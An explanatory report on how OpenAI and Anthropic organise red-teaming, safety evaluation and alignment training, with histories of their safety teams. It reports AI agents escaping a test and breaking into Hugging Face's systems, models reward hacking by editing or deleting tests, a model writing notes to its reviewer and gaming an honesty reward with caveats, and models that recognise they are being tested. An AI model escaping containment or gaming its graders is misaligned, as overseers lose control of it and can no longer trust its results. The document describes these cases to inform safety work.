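# How frontier AI developers organise red-teaming, safety evaluation and alignment training

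## What the three functions are, and where they act in a model's life

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also do three kinds of safety work. In red-teaming, they attack a model on purpose to find its failures. In safety evaluation, they measure it against stated criteria, such as how well it can break into a computer network or how often it refuses dangerous requests. In alignment training, they train it to act as they intend. Each of these is a function, meaning a kind of work that someone has to do, whichever team does it.

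### Where the functions come from

Red-teaming takes its name from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security, with teams that played the attacker against classified systems. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise to that date.

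The military sense of "red team" was wider than the one now common in AI. The Defense Science Board, in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), used the term for any group that an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. Such a group might play the adversary, act as devil's advocate or offer a judgement from outside the usual channels. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies mostly test what they have already built, whereas the older practice began by questioning the plan.

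Safety evaluation grew out of standards work. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards institute NIST, defines evaluation as using a documented method to determine whether, or how far, something meets documented criteria. The umbrella term is TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), and NIST takes several of the definitions under it from the ISO 9000 and ISO 17000 families of international standards. Red-teaming's place in this scheme is unsettled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) places it inside TEVV, while NIST warns that some uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with one another and with usage in other fields.

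An evaluator sets the criteria before the first run and keeps them constant, so that two models, or two versions of one model, get comparable scores. A red-teamer instead changes the attack as the model responds, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as a key advantage over benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). This makes red-team results harder to compare, because they can also depend on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

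A clean result from either kind of work is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, especially when the harm is rare. If a model misbehaves once in a hundred attempts, 300 independent trials would all come out clean only about 5% of the time, so 300 clean trials are fair evidence that the true rate is lower. For a failure that occurs once in a million attempts, the same confidence takes about three million trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a limit of this kind formally, compares eight evaluation suites with it, and finds them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The limit also applies to red-teaming. On Kaur's analysis, an attack is stronger evidence the more its results differ between a safe and an unsafe model, and a high success rate alone does not show how much they differ.

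Red-teamers pass their findings to evaluators. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing red-teaming as a qualitative precursor to automated, quantitative evaluation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar process. When staff identify a new way for a model to fail, they often build a fixed set of tasks around it and track the results across later models. OpenAI also uses AI agents to provoke misaligned behaviour, and this kind of automation makes it harder to distinguish searching for failures from measuring them.

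Unlike red-teaming and safety evaluation, alignment training changes the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines alignment as "the work of making AI systems behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". The training grew out of research on learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. In 2022 Anthropic published a variant, Constitutional AI, that relies on a written set of principles. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent, and conceded that current models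 do not yet fully reflect the new text. Evaluators and red-teamers check how closely a model's behaviour matches such a document.

### One model from pretraining to release

Heron is an imaginary model whose developer works roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic say they do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The research stage covers the first two steps of Heron's training.

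In pretraining, Heron learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing and code. The alignment staff have little behaviour to shape yet. They write the description of intended conduct and prepare data for the next step, then give both to the people who will run it. Red-teamers can look for weaknesses in the plan. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that they ask, before anyone builds the system, what it must never do and how an adversary might use it for other purposes. The answers go to the designers. Evaluators test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model.

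They start this early because of the developer's safety framework, the published rules that link a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. Twelve companies had published one by the time of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, compares three early policies. They typically call for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting if the safeguards fall short. The policies also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, whatever the plans for release.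 Applying the Critical rule therefore requires evaluating the model during development.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). Heron attempts tasks, a program or model called the grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. On many tasks Heron writes out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Alignment staff have their greatest influence at this stage, because Heron will do more of whatever the graders reward. At OpenAI the work includes improving the models that assign rewards so that they discourage unsafe behaviour, training for honesty about the model's own actions, and reducing reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 add a manual review of training data and penalties for exploiting the test environment, as The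 Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They would also hide the chain of thought from automated graders. If a grader punished reasoning that revealed misbehaviour, Heron could learn to leave such reasoning out, and people monitoring the model would lose their best evidence.

This work produces a new checkpoint, which goes to the evaluators. They count signs of misaligned behaviour as training proceeds, and OpenAI uses such counts to decide whether to continue or modify a run. The evaluators also watch for evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is being tested.

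Red-teamers at this step attack the systems around Heron more than Heron itself. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since set teams of its strongest models to attack its own containment by trying to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents that should be isolated from them. Any successful escape is reported to the engineers who maintain the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model runs. This partly answers the complaint that AI red-teaming covers only models, though it still tests something already built.

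Monitoring runs alongside all of this. It can use classifiers, which are models that sort their input into categories, such as harmful and harmless. In August 2026, OpenAI described a system in which classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) and pass suspicious cases to slower, more compute-intensive automated investigators. OpenAI said this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

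Once Heron passes its review, the developer's employees begin to use it for practical work, a stage called internal deployment. During training, OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less sure of the model's alignment. As the model gains access to real systems, safety depends more on the alignment itself. Evaluators can now compare test results with ordinary use. When OpenAI did so, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, though one might fear the opposite. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests were still of some use for ranking models. Red-teamers can play a careless or malicious employee, a risk that most AI experts fail to consider, according to Majumdar and colleagues. The owners of the internal tools need the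 red-teamers' findings, and the alignment staff need the failures from daily use for further training.

Before public release, outside experts become involved. OpenAI told the OECD, in a filing for the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, that it combines automated attacks with human ones and draws on a network of external experts. Evaluators test the near-final model and compare the results with the thresholds. In *Path to Astra*, in September 2026, OpenAI judged for the first time that one of its models, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The alignment staff may still have time to correct a fault at this point, but any correction changes the model, so the earlier measurements were made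 on a slightly different one.

The results go to the people who decide on release and, in part, to the public. Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing its capabilities, limitations and safety test results. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, which set out its decisions on whether to continue development and deployment. These go to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect board members. After release, the developer continues the work using reports from users, flaws that outsiders are paid for finding, and signs of misuse. If these findings never reach the people who train and test Heron's successor, the developer will have to discover the same failures again.

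### Functions and teams

Developers split and combine the three functions across teams, so a team's name is a poor guide to the functions it holds. In an account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that measured dangerous capabilities, several research teams that shared the work on safety and alignment, and platform safety teams that wrote usage policies, monitored use and enforced the rules. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team works with outside experts to test models against the company's usage policy, work that Anthropic lists separately from red-teaming. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team does more than attack models, and its blog carries research on emerging risks such as automated AI research.

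A function can also exist without a team. The Defense Science Board observed that in rare cases an organisation's culture encourages challenge so strongly that the organisation acts as its own red team. More often, a function without a team probably goes unperformed. The Board also noted that the team is only one element of red-teaming, which also includes whom the team reports to, how it deals with the owners of the work it attacks, and how the organisation uses its findings. A company can therefore employ excellent red-teamers and still lack the function if their reports go to someone with no power to act on them.

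Monitoring has the opposite problem, in that each of the three teams could reasonably assume another one owns it. Its classifiers measure behaviour, as an evaluation does, its alarms may reveal a failure that red-teamers missed, and its records can feed alignment training.

### Doing, deciding and answering

A team that is "responsible for safety" may do the safety work, decide what happens as a result, or be accountable when it fails. Developers often give these roles to different people. At OpenAI, researchers and engineers build the safeguards and run the tests. As OpenAI explained when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient and recommends approval, further evaluation or stronger protection, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A board committee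 oversees those decisions.

Some decisions cannot wait for that procedure. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The people closest to the work also make this decision. Three teams share the duty, so it is unclear who acts if they disagree.

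It is harder to establish who answers for the work. The US Navy found one solution in the early 1970s, when it set up a standing programme to look for weaknesses in its own missile submarines. The Defense Science Board credited the programme's long life partly to its freedom to criticise and its direct accountability to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's management chain and could order corrections. AI developers are also accountable to outsiders, and legislators increasingly use the companies' own safety frameworks for this purpose, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit is against the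 company, and a framework that names an adviser and a decision-maker may still not settle which executive, committee or team inside it should answer for any one of those incidents.

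## Deciding which team owns each function

A developer must assign each function to someone before anyone can be held accountable for it. It can put its safety specialists in one central team, embed them in the research and product teams, or embed them and have a single head of safety oversee them all. OpenAI has moved between versions of these designs since 2023, but it is hard to judge the designs from its history because senior people left and commercial priorities shifted during the reorganisations.

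### A central team, embedded specialists or a mixture

Suppose an evaluator finds, a few weeks before Heron's planned release, that the model can break into fairly well-protected software without help. What happens next depends a good deal on who the evaluator works for.

In a central safety team, the evaluator reports to a head of safety whose success does not depend on Heron shipping on time. The evaluator can write up the finding without softening it, and the head of safety can take it to the people who decide on release. The US Navy's submarine programme separated safety from delivery in a similar way.

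A central team also sees results from every kind of test, which matters because risks can combine. A model just below the threshold for cyber-attacks is more worrying if other tests show that it ignores limits on its access. Two specialists in separate departments might each report a tolerable result and never discuss the combined risk. A central team also helps people outside it, because they know whom to question. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's Preparedness team, which regulators, reporters and the company's own staff could hold to its judgements.

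The weakness of a central team is its distance from the engineering. Its members may not see a model until the engineers have made the choices that matter, and they may test it with poorer tools than the engineers use, which makes the model look less capable than it is. The Next Web describes a further danger, that colleagues may file the team's warnings without acting on them, which can leave even an entirely independent team with little effect.

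Embedding solves much of that. An evaluator who sits with the people training Heron sees each checkpoint as it appears, knows which tools raise its scores, and can ask for a fix the same week. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a similar reason when he moved the company's safety teams into research in July 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, he wanted safety work to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Alignment training can hardly be organised any other way, because it consists of changing the training run, its data and its graders. A team outside research could advise on those changes, but the people running the training would still have to make them.

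An embedded evaluator's manager may also be responsible for Heron's launch date, and can put pressure on the evaluator through requests that may be reasonable in themselves, such as one more run under more favourable conditions or a summary that puts the good news first. Critics of OpenAI's July change argued that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

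Embedding also spreads knowledge across teams, so a problem outside both the cyber specialist's field and the biology specialist's may have no owner. Still, a central team does not guarantee that information will reach the people who need it, and OpenAI had trouble with this while it still had a head of Preparedness. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal team saw early signs of the agents' behaviour in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp its significance.

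A mixed design is meant to keep specialists close to the research and product teams without losing the overview. The specialists work inside those teams, while a common head sets the methods, reads the results from every field and takes concerns to the people who decide on release. For Heron, the evaluator would work beside the engineers but could send the finding to the head of safety without the engineering manager's consent.

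That last condition is the one most likely to fail. A specialist with two managers tends to follow whichever one controls pay, promotion and assignments. If that is the engineering manager, the head of safety may learn only what the engineering team chooses to pass on. If the head of safety reports to the executive who runs research, disputes between safety and research are decided by someone responsible for both. That executive may judge them well, but safety then has little structural independence above the level of the head. The head can also become a bottleneck if the role covers too many fields to follow any of them closely.

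This assumes that each function should have a single owner, which David Robinson's criticisms of OpenAI give some reason to doubt. Robinson, whose resignation became public in October 2026, says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* summarises his essay for The Atlantic, in which he argued that AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe. For Heron, this would mean some overlap between teams. Embedded evaluators would test the model throughout training, and a small central team would repeat the most important tests before release. The overlap takes staff time and computing power, and it helps only if the second team chooses its own methods. The teams also need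 a rule for what to do when their results differ.

Which team should own a function depends on the function. Alignment training gains the most from being close to research. Evaluators and red-teamers need to work closely with researchers to do their jobs well, but they also need enough distance from them for others to trust the results, so the case for a mixed or overlapping structure is strongest for these two functions. A company that moves all three functions together, into research or out of it, probably puts at least one in the wrong place.

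### OpenAI's changes from 2023 to 2026

By the end of 2023 OpenAI had several specialised teams, divided partly by how far ahead their work was aimed. Safety Systems dealt with misuse of existing models and products, while Superalignment worked on safety standards for future models far more capable than people, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* ("Head of OpenAI's safety department has left the company"). Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the third team, Preparedness, in 2023 to check models for catastrophic risks before public release, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*.

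On paper, this made one team clearly responsible for evaluating dangerous capabilities and separated that work from long-term alignment research. The arrangement began to break down within months.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team first, in May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". When OpenAI announced the team in 2023, it pledged 20% of the company's computing power to it, but *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* cites a report in Fortune that the team never received what it was promised. Being a separate team with prominent leaders and a public mandate did not protect Superalignment, and if the report is right, it depended on other people for the resource it needed most.

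The loss of staff went beyond that team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who was by then a critic of the company, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that by his own count only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained by August 2024. AGI roughly means autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. He said that people had given up individually, and that some who stayed had joined other teams where they could work on similar projects. So part of the work continued after the team ended, though with fewer people and no common leader that he mentioned.

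In 2024, OpenAI moved Mądry to a research job on AI reasoning, and other Preparedness researchers left soon afterwards, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. Johannes Heidecke succeeded Lilian Weng as head of Safety Systems the same year. In October, Miles Brundage resigned as senior adviser on AGI readiness. OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and spread its work across other departments.

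In September 2024, shortly before Brundage left, OpenAI created a team called Mission Alignment under Joshua Achiam. It lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity, which is a different job from making a model behave as intended, although The Next Web calls the team Superalignment's successor. Closing it may have weakened internal advocacy for the mission, but there is little reason to think it removed much capacity for alignment training.

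In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead its Preparedness team. It had spent part of 2025 looking for a new head, at a salary of $550,000 plus equity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he looked forward to working with Scandinaro on changes "across our entire company", which suggests that the head of this central team has influence well outside it.

The largest change came in July 2026, when Chen told staff in a memo obtained by Wired that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. According to Wong's *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired*, Glaese had been vice-president of research and head of alignment. She became vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke left the company, and Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of Safety Systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement.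 According to The Next Web, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

The divisions of 2023 had already blurred before the safety teams moved under Glaese. According to The Next Web, Heidecke's work covered model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and the preparedness evaluations for dangerous capabilities, so one executive was involved in both shaping models and measuring what they could do. The July change put both kinds of work under an executive who also ran research.

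The reorganisation also came at a bad time. Heidecke left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* relayed a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a "messy reorganization" as the escapes came to light. The timing does not show that the reorganisation contributed to the break-in. The agents sent their first unauthorised messages in May, well before the July memo.

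The departures and Leike's complaint support commentators' usual view that these closures are part of a single decline. The closures themselves are weaker evidence than they look, because some of the staff continued related work and Mission Alignment probably did little of the work its name suggests. The stronger criticism is the lack of continuity. A person who has to tell an impatient company that a model is not ready needs credibility with colleagues, which takes time to build. Preparedness lost its founder in 2024, needed a new head again in 2025, and had its next one for about five months.

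### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. Other journalists repeated the story, including Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The Next Web reported that nobody seemed to have lost a job, but that no single team had an overview of all the work any longer.

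An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to "Saachi Jain, our head of safety". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. The Next Web added the denial to its article on 18 August and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

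The Financial Times and OpenAI both describe senior people dividing the work by subject, with one responsible for cyber risk and another for biology. OpenAI added a third subject and named a common head, neither of which contradicts the Financial Times. The two accounts disagree about whether the people doing this work still form a team. The Financial Times described something close to embedding, while OpenAI's statement fits a mixed design, but the same arrangement could fit both descriptions.

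To settle the matter, it would help to know whether the subject leads have their own staff or borrow people from other managers, whether anyone below Jain compares results across subjects, and whether Preparedness still has its own budget. The spokesperson's statement did not cover any of this or mention a head of Preparedness. Until someone outside the company can check, it is fair to say that OpenAI divided the work by subject under a common head, but not that it stopped assessing catastrophic risks.

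Later events support this cautious reading. In early August, after the team had supposedly closed, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities. It later placed Astra at the Critical threshold. Somebody inside the company was therefore still measuring dangerous capabilities, and the company was responding. The episode is evidence that the function survived, but it is little evidence of which team now owns it, because OpenAI did not say who made the August decision.

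As of 18 August 2026, Jain was head of safety and Scandinaro no longer ran Preparedness. In July, Jain had been interim head of Safety Systems. The spokesperson dropped both "interim" and "Systems" from her title, which might mean that the appointment is permanent or the job is wider, or might only be shorthand. Glaese had become vice-president of research and safety in July. Scandinaro had stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI. This work overlaps with one of the three subjects in the spokesperson's statement, so he may be one of the leads under Jain, but the spokesperson named nobody else.

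### How Anthropic divides the work

Besides Safeguards and the Frontier Red Team, Anthropic names two relevant teams on its Transparency Hub, a set of pages about its voluntary commitments. As of July 2026, Anthropic was publishing research into possible future risks on the Alignment Science team's blog. A compliance team sought outside certifications, and Anthropic has obtained one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

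This describes what teams specialise in better than it describes which functions they own. Anthropic writes "we" and names no team when it discusses regular evaluations for catastrophic risks, internal red-teaming and pre-release tests. A natural guess is that the Frontier Red Team does the red-teaming. Guessing that Alignment Science does the alignment training is also natural but riskier, because researching how to align models and training a commercial model are different jobs, and a company can easily give them to different people.

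Anthropic is more open about the difficulty of working across teams. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap publishes safety goals with target dates in four main areas: security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive an unredacted version. The company says many of the goals require people in different departments to coordinate across reporting lines, and it hopes that publishing the goals will force them to do so. Whatever its formal structure, Anthropic therefore relies partly on shared deadlines for coordination that a common head of safety might provide elsewhere.

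The method seems to work best for projects with a clear end. Anthropic planned to build an automated red-teaming system by January 2027 and reported success in October 2026. The system attacked the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, and its results matched or beat the best submissions from outside bounty hunters in all 24 comparisons. A security project slipped from May to September because the company moved people to more urgent work, and the published dates made the delay visible.

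Continuing duties are harder to manage this way. As part of another goal, Anthropic added an extra review of whether a sample of its training data and rewards matched the constitution for its Claude models. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later run also found nothing, and in October 2026 Anthropic retired the goal in its current form. That may be sensible, and the results are some evidence for leaving such checks to people close to the work. But a second review that looks for the same faults as the first will tend to miss the same things, so two empty results do not show that an independent review would be useless. Once a goal like this leaves the list, the duty no longer has a public deadline and depends on whichever team owns it.

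Anthropic's most ambitious plan for an overview relies on AI systems rather than a central team. By January 2027, the company wants to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development, which AI systems would search for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. In principle, this could give a small group the full picture that embedded specialists lack, but someone would still have to review the alerts and follow up with the teams responsible. Anthropic labels the goal "cross-cutting" and does not name an owner for it.

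The table below compares the two companies. A dash means the documents and statements discussed above don't name a team or person.

| Function | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | — | Frontier Red Team, to judge by its name |
| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | Leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, under Saachi Jain (August 2026) | — |
| Tests against the usage policy | — | Safeguards, with outside experts |
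| Alignment research | Several research teams (2025) | Alignment Science |
| Alignment training of released models | — | — |
| Writing and enforcing usage rules | Platform safety teams (2025) | — |
| Common head | Jain for safety, with the safety teams under Mia Glaese | — |

Both companies describe red-teaming, capability evaluations and alignment training at length but say less about who does them, especially for alignment training. A dash therefore does not prove that the work goes undone. Two companies are also a small sample, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI may divide the work quite differently.

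### What titles and organisation charts can show

Reports of Robinson's departure show how unreliable a title can be. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) described him as an employee who says he led the writing of launch safety reports. Asianet Newsable called him OpenAI's "safety lead", and Kommersant called him head of its safety department. Two months earlier, OpenAI had given the title "head of safety" to Jain. Robinson was an experienced author of safety reports, but a reader who saw only Kommersant's headline would conclude that OpenAI had lost the executive in charge of safety.

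Robinson oversaw the writing of those reports for 12 launches. He probably knew a great deal about what the tests had found, but the job as described carries no power to delay a launch. Conversely, an executive with "research" in their title can end up deciding what a safety team may do. OpenAI's arrangement since July comes close to this, because Glaese's title covers both research and safety.

An organisation chart is more useful than a title because it shows who manages whom. OpenAI's reporting lines show that a disagreement between safety and research could reach Glaese before it reached anyone without research duties. They don't show how she would settle it, or whether Jain could bypass her and go to the groups that advise on releases. An organisation chart also would not have shown that Superalignment was short of computing power, if Fortune's report was correct.

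Written powers, and occasions when a safety leader has used them, are evidence that the leader has authority. It also helps to know who can dismiss the leader, who allocates the team's computing power, and whether the team's findings have ever changed a launch date. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would set clearer rules for which teams must respond to a warning and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Such rules are more concrete than a new title because they can be checked against what people do when the next warning comes.

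## Running alignment training

Alignment training starts with a written description of how a model should behave. Staff turn the description into tasks and graders, check the tasks for faults, run the training and look at what the model has learned. Someone then accepts, repairs or discards the resulting checkpoint. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic described mistakes they had made in this process. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is especially useful because it mentions which teams handled several of the steps.

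### Writing down the intended behaviour

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opened with three company goals: to deploy models that empower users and developers, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI's "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage. The October 2026 revision puts more weight on how the model itself behaves. It supplements faithfulness to human intent with harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to CNA, faithfulness requires a model to understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, because following an instruction literally may not be enough.

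This probably makes the text harder to train on, because a program can often check whether Heron followed an instruction literally, but someone or something has to judge whether it did what the user meant. Still, OpenAI had good reason to move away from literal obedience. A user who tells Heron to get the tests passing presumably wants working code, but Heron could arguably follow that instruction literally by deleting the failing tests.

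A model also needs to know whose intentions count when people disagree. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) handles this with a chain of command, which consists of the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It argued that it would be judging morality at a very broad level if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of the social good.

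In 2023, Anthropic's researchers explored whether models can learn general ethical behaviour from one written principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", in an experiment listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. For Claude itself, Anthropic uses a fuller constitution. A constitution is attractive because it makes the values explicit, whereas large-scale human feedback leaves them implicit in the choices of the people who compare answers.

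Even an explicit specification can be unclear. In October 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported testing models from four developers on more than 300,000 queries that forced them to trade one value against another. They found thousands of cases where the developers' specifications contradicted themselves or allowed more than one interpretation. Two people writing graders from the same ambiguous passage could reward opposite behaviour without either making a mistake. The developer therefore needs someone with the authority to decide what the passage means and, preferably, to change it.

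### Turning the text into data and graders

Suppose the description asks Heron to be honest about its own actions. The alignment staff write situations in which honesty is inconvenient. For example, Heron runs a program, one test fails, and the user asks whether everything worked. The staff can write good answers for Heron to imitate, or they can build an RL environment, which is a task with an automatic reward. The environment contains the instructions, the files and tools Heron can use, and the grader, which in this case can compare Heron's report with the test log.

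That comparison works because Heron did not write the log. Most of the five values in the new Model Spec have no similar record to compare answers against. A grader for care or transparency has to read and judge the answer, and may reward surface features such as a frank tone or a long list of uncertainties.

Another method is to teach the model the specification itself. In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a version called Model Spec Midtraining. They trained models to understand their specification before the main alignment training, and found that this improved how the models generalised from the later training. OpenAI said publicly in October that it was also looking for new methods to help models internalise its principles. A specification therefore describes how a developer wants a model to behave, and judging whether the released model does so requires other evidence.

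It also matters which model wrote the training examples. Anthropic's research on subliminal learning found that training on well-behaved reasoning written by a misaligned model can make the new model misaligned. If an older model writes some of Heron's training examples, a reviewer could approve every one and still pass on a fault to Heron. Recording which model wrote each example would at least let the developer find the affected data later.

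Developers have only partly disclosed which teams run alignment training. Anthropic mentions an alignment training team and an RL team that work together to improve environments. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was applying its core alignment techniques at more stages of training for its most capable models, with more training on behaviour that could harm external systems. It did not name the team responsible.

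### Reviewing the environments

Faults in an environment can teach the model the wrong lesson. The grader may accept a result Heron got by cheating, or a missing file may make the task impossible, so Heron can earn the reward only by cheating. Anthropic has found that environments with either fault contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. A misconfigured environment can also give the grader information it should not have, such as the model's chain of thought.

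Comparing a task with the constitution, as Anthropic's retired extra review did, will not reveal most of these faults. For example, a task that asks for a working program is consistent with any sensible constitution, but if the model can edit the tests that decide its reward, training may reward it for doing so. To find such faults, the reviewer has to try to cheat on the task, which makes this part of alignment training a kind of red-teaming.

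Anthropic has been building tools to detect reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to hack rewards the company did not detect until late in training. The company started with a few classifiers and eventually reviewed every environment automatically before and during training runs. A person then had to rule on each flagged environment.

Each environment has an owner who can test and fix it, and Anthropic has separate teams for environment quality and for monitoring. This division is sensible because the person who built a task is poorly placed to see how a model might cheat on it. Anthropic does not say which team the human reviewers belonged to or whether they had any stake in keeping an environment in use.

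### Anthropic's repairs in spring 2026

In February 2026, while Anthropic was training its forthcoming model, Mythos Preview, with RL, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in their instructions, but the model had started writing these notes on tasks that didn't mention one. It had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats.

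Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned the behaviour, changed the environments and resumed. Training the model to stop writing the notes instead might have removed the visible habit but left a more general tendency to write for the grader. A rollback avoids this problem if the developer notices the behaviour soon enough and has kept a clean checkpoint.

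OpenAI calls the general tendency reward-seeking, meaning that a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. It reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models have reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting. Mythos Preview's notes look like a mild case, though they do not show what the model was representing internally.

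The rollback dealt with one run, but by spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and reward hacks and misconfigurations were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them. The company also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. It traced this to several misconfigurations in the environment stack, the shared code that the environments run on, and found other problems that had built up there.

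In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. The environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the stack while each environment's owners tested and repaired it. Every reward and environment had to meet an agreed specification, and new technical measures reduced the risk of accidental training on chains of thought. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and a repaired environment needed new certification before it could enter another training run.

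During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repair. Some were flagged for reward hacking, while others had broken tasks or were misconfigured. Anthropic had presumably used some of the flawed environments to train earlier models.

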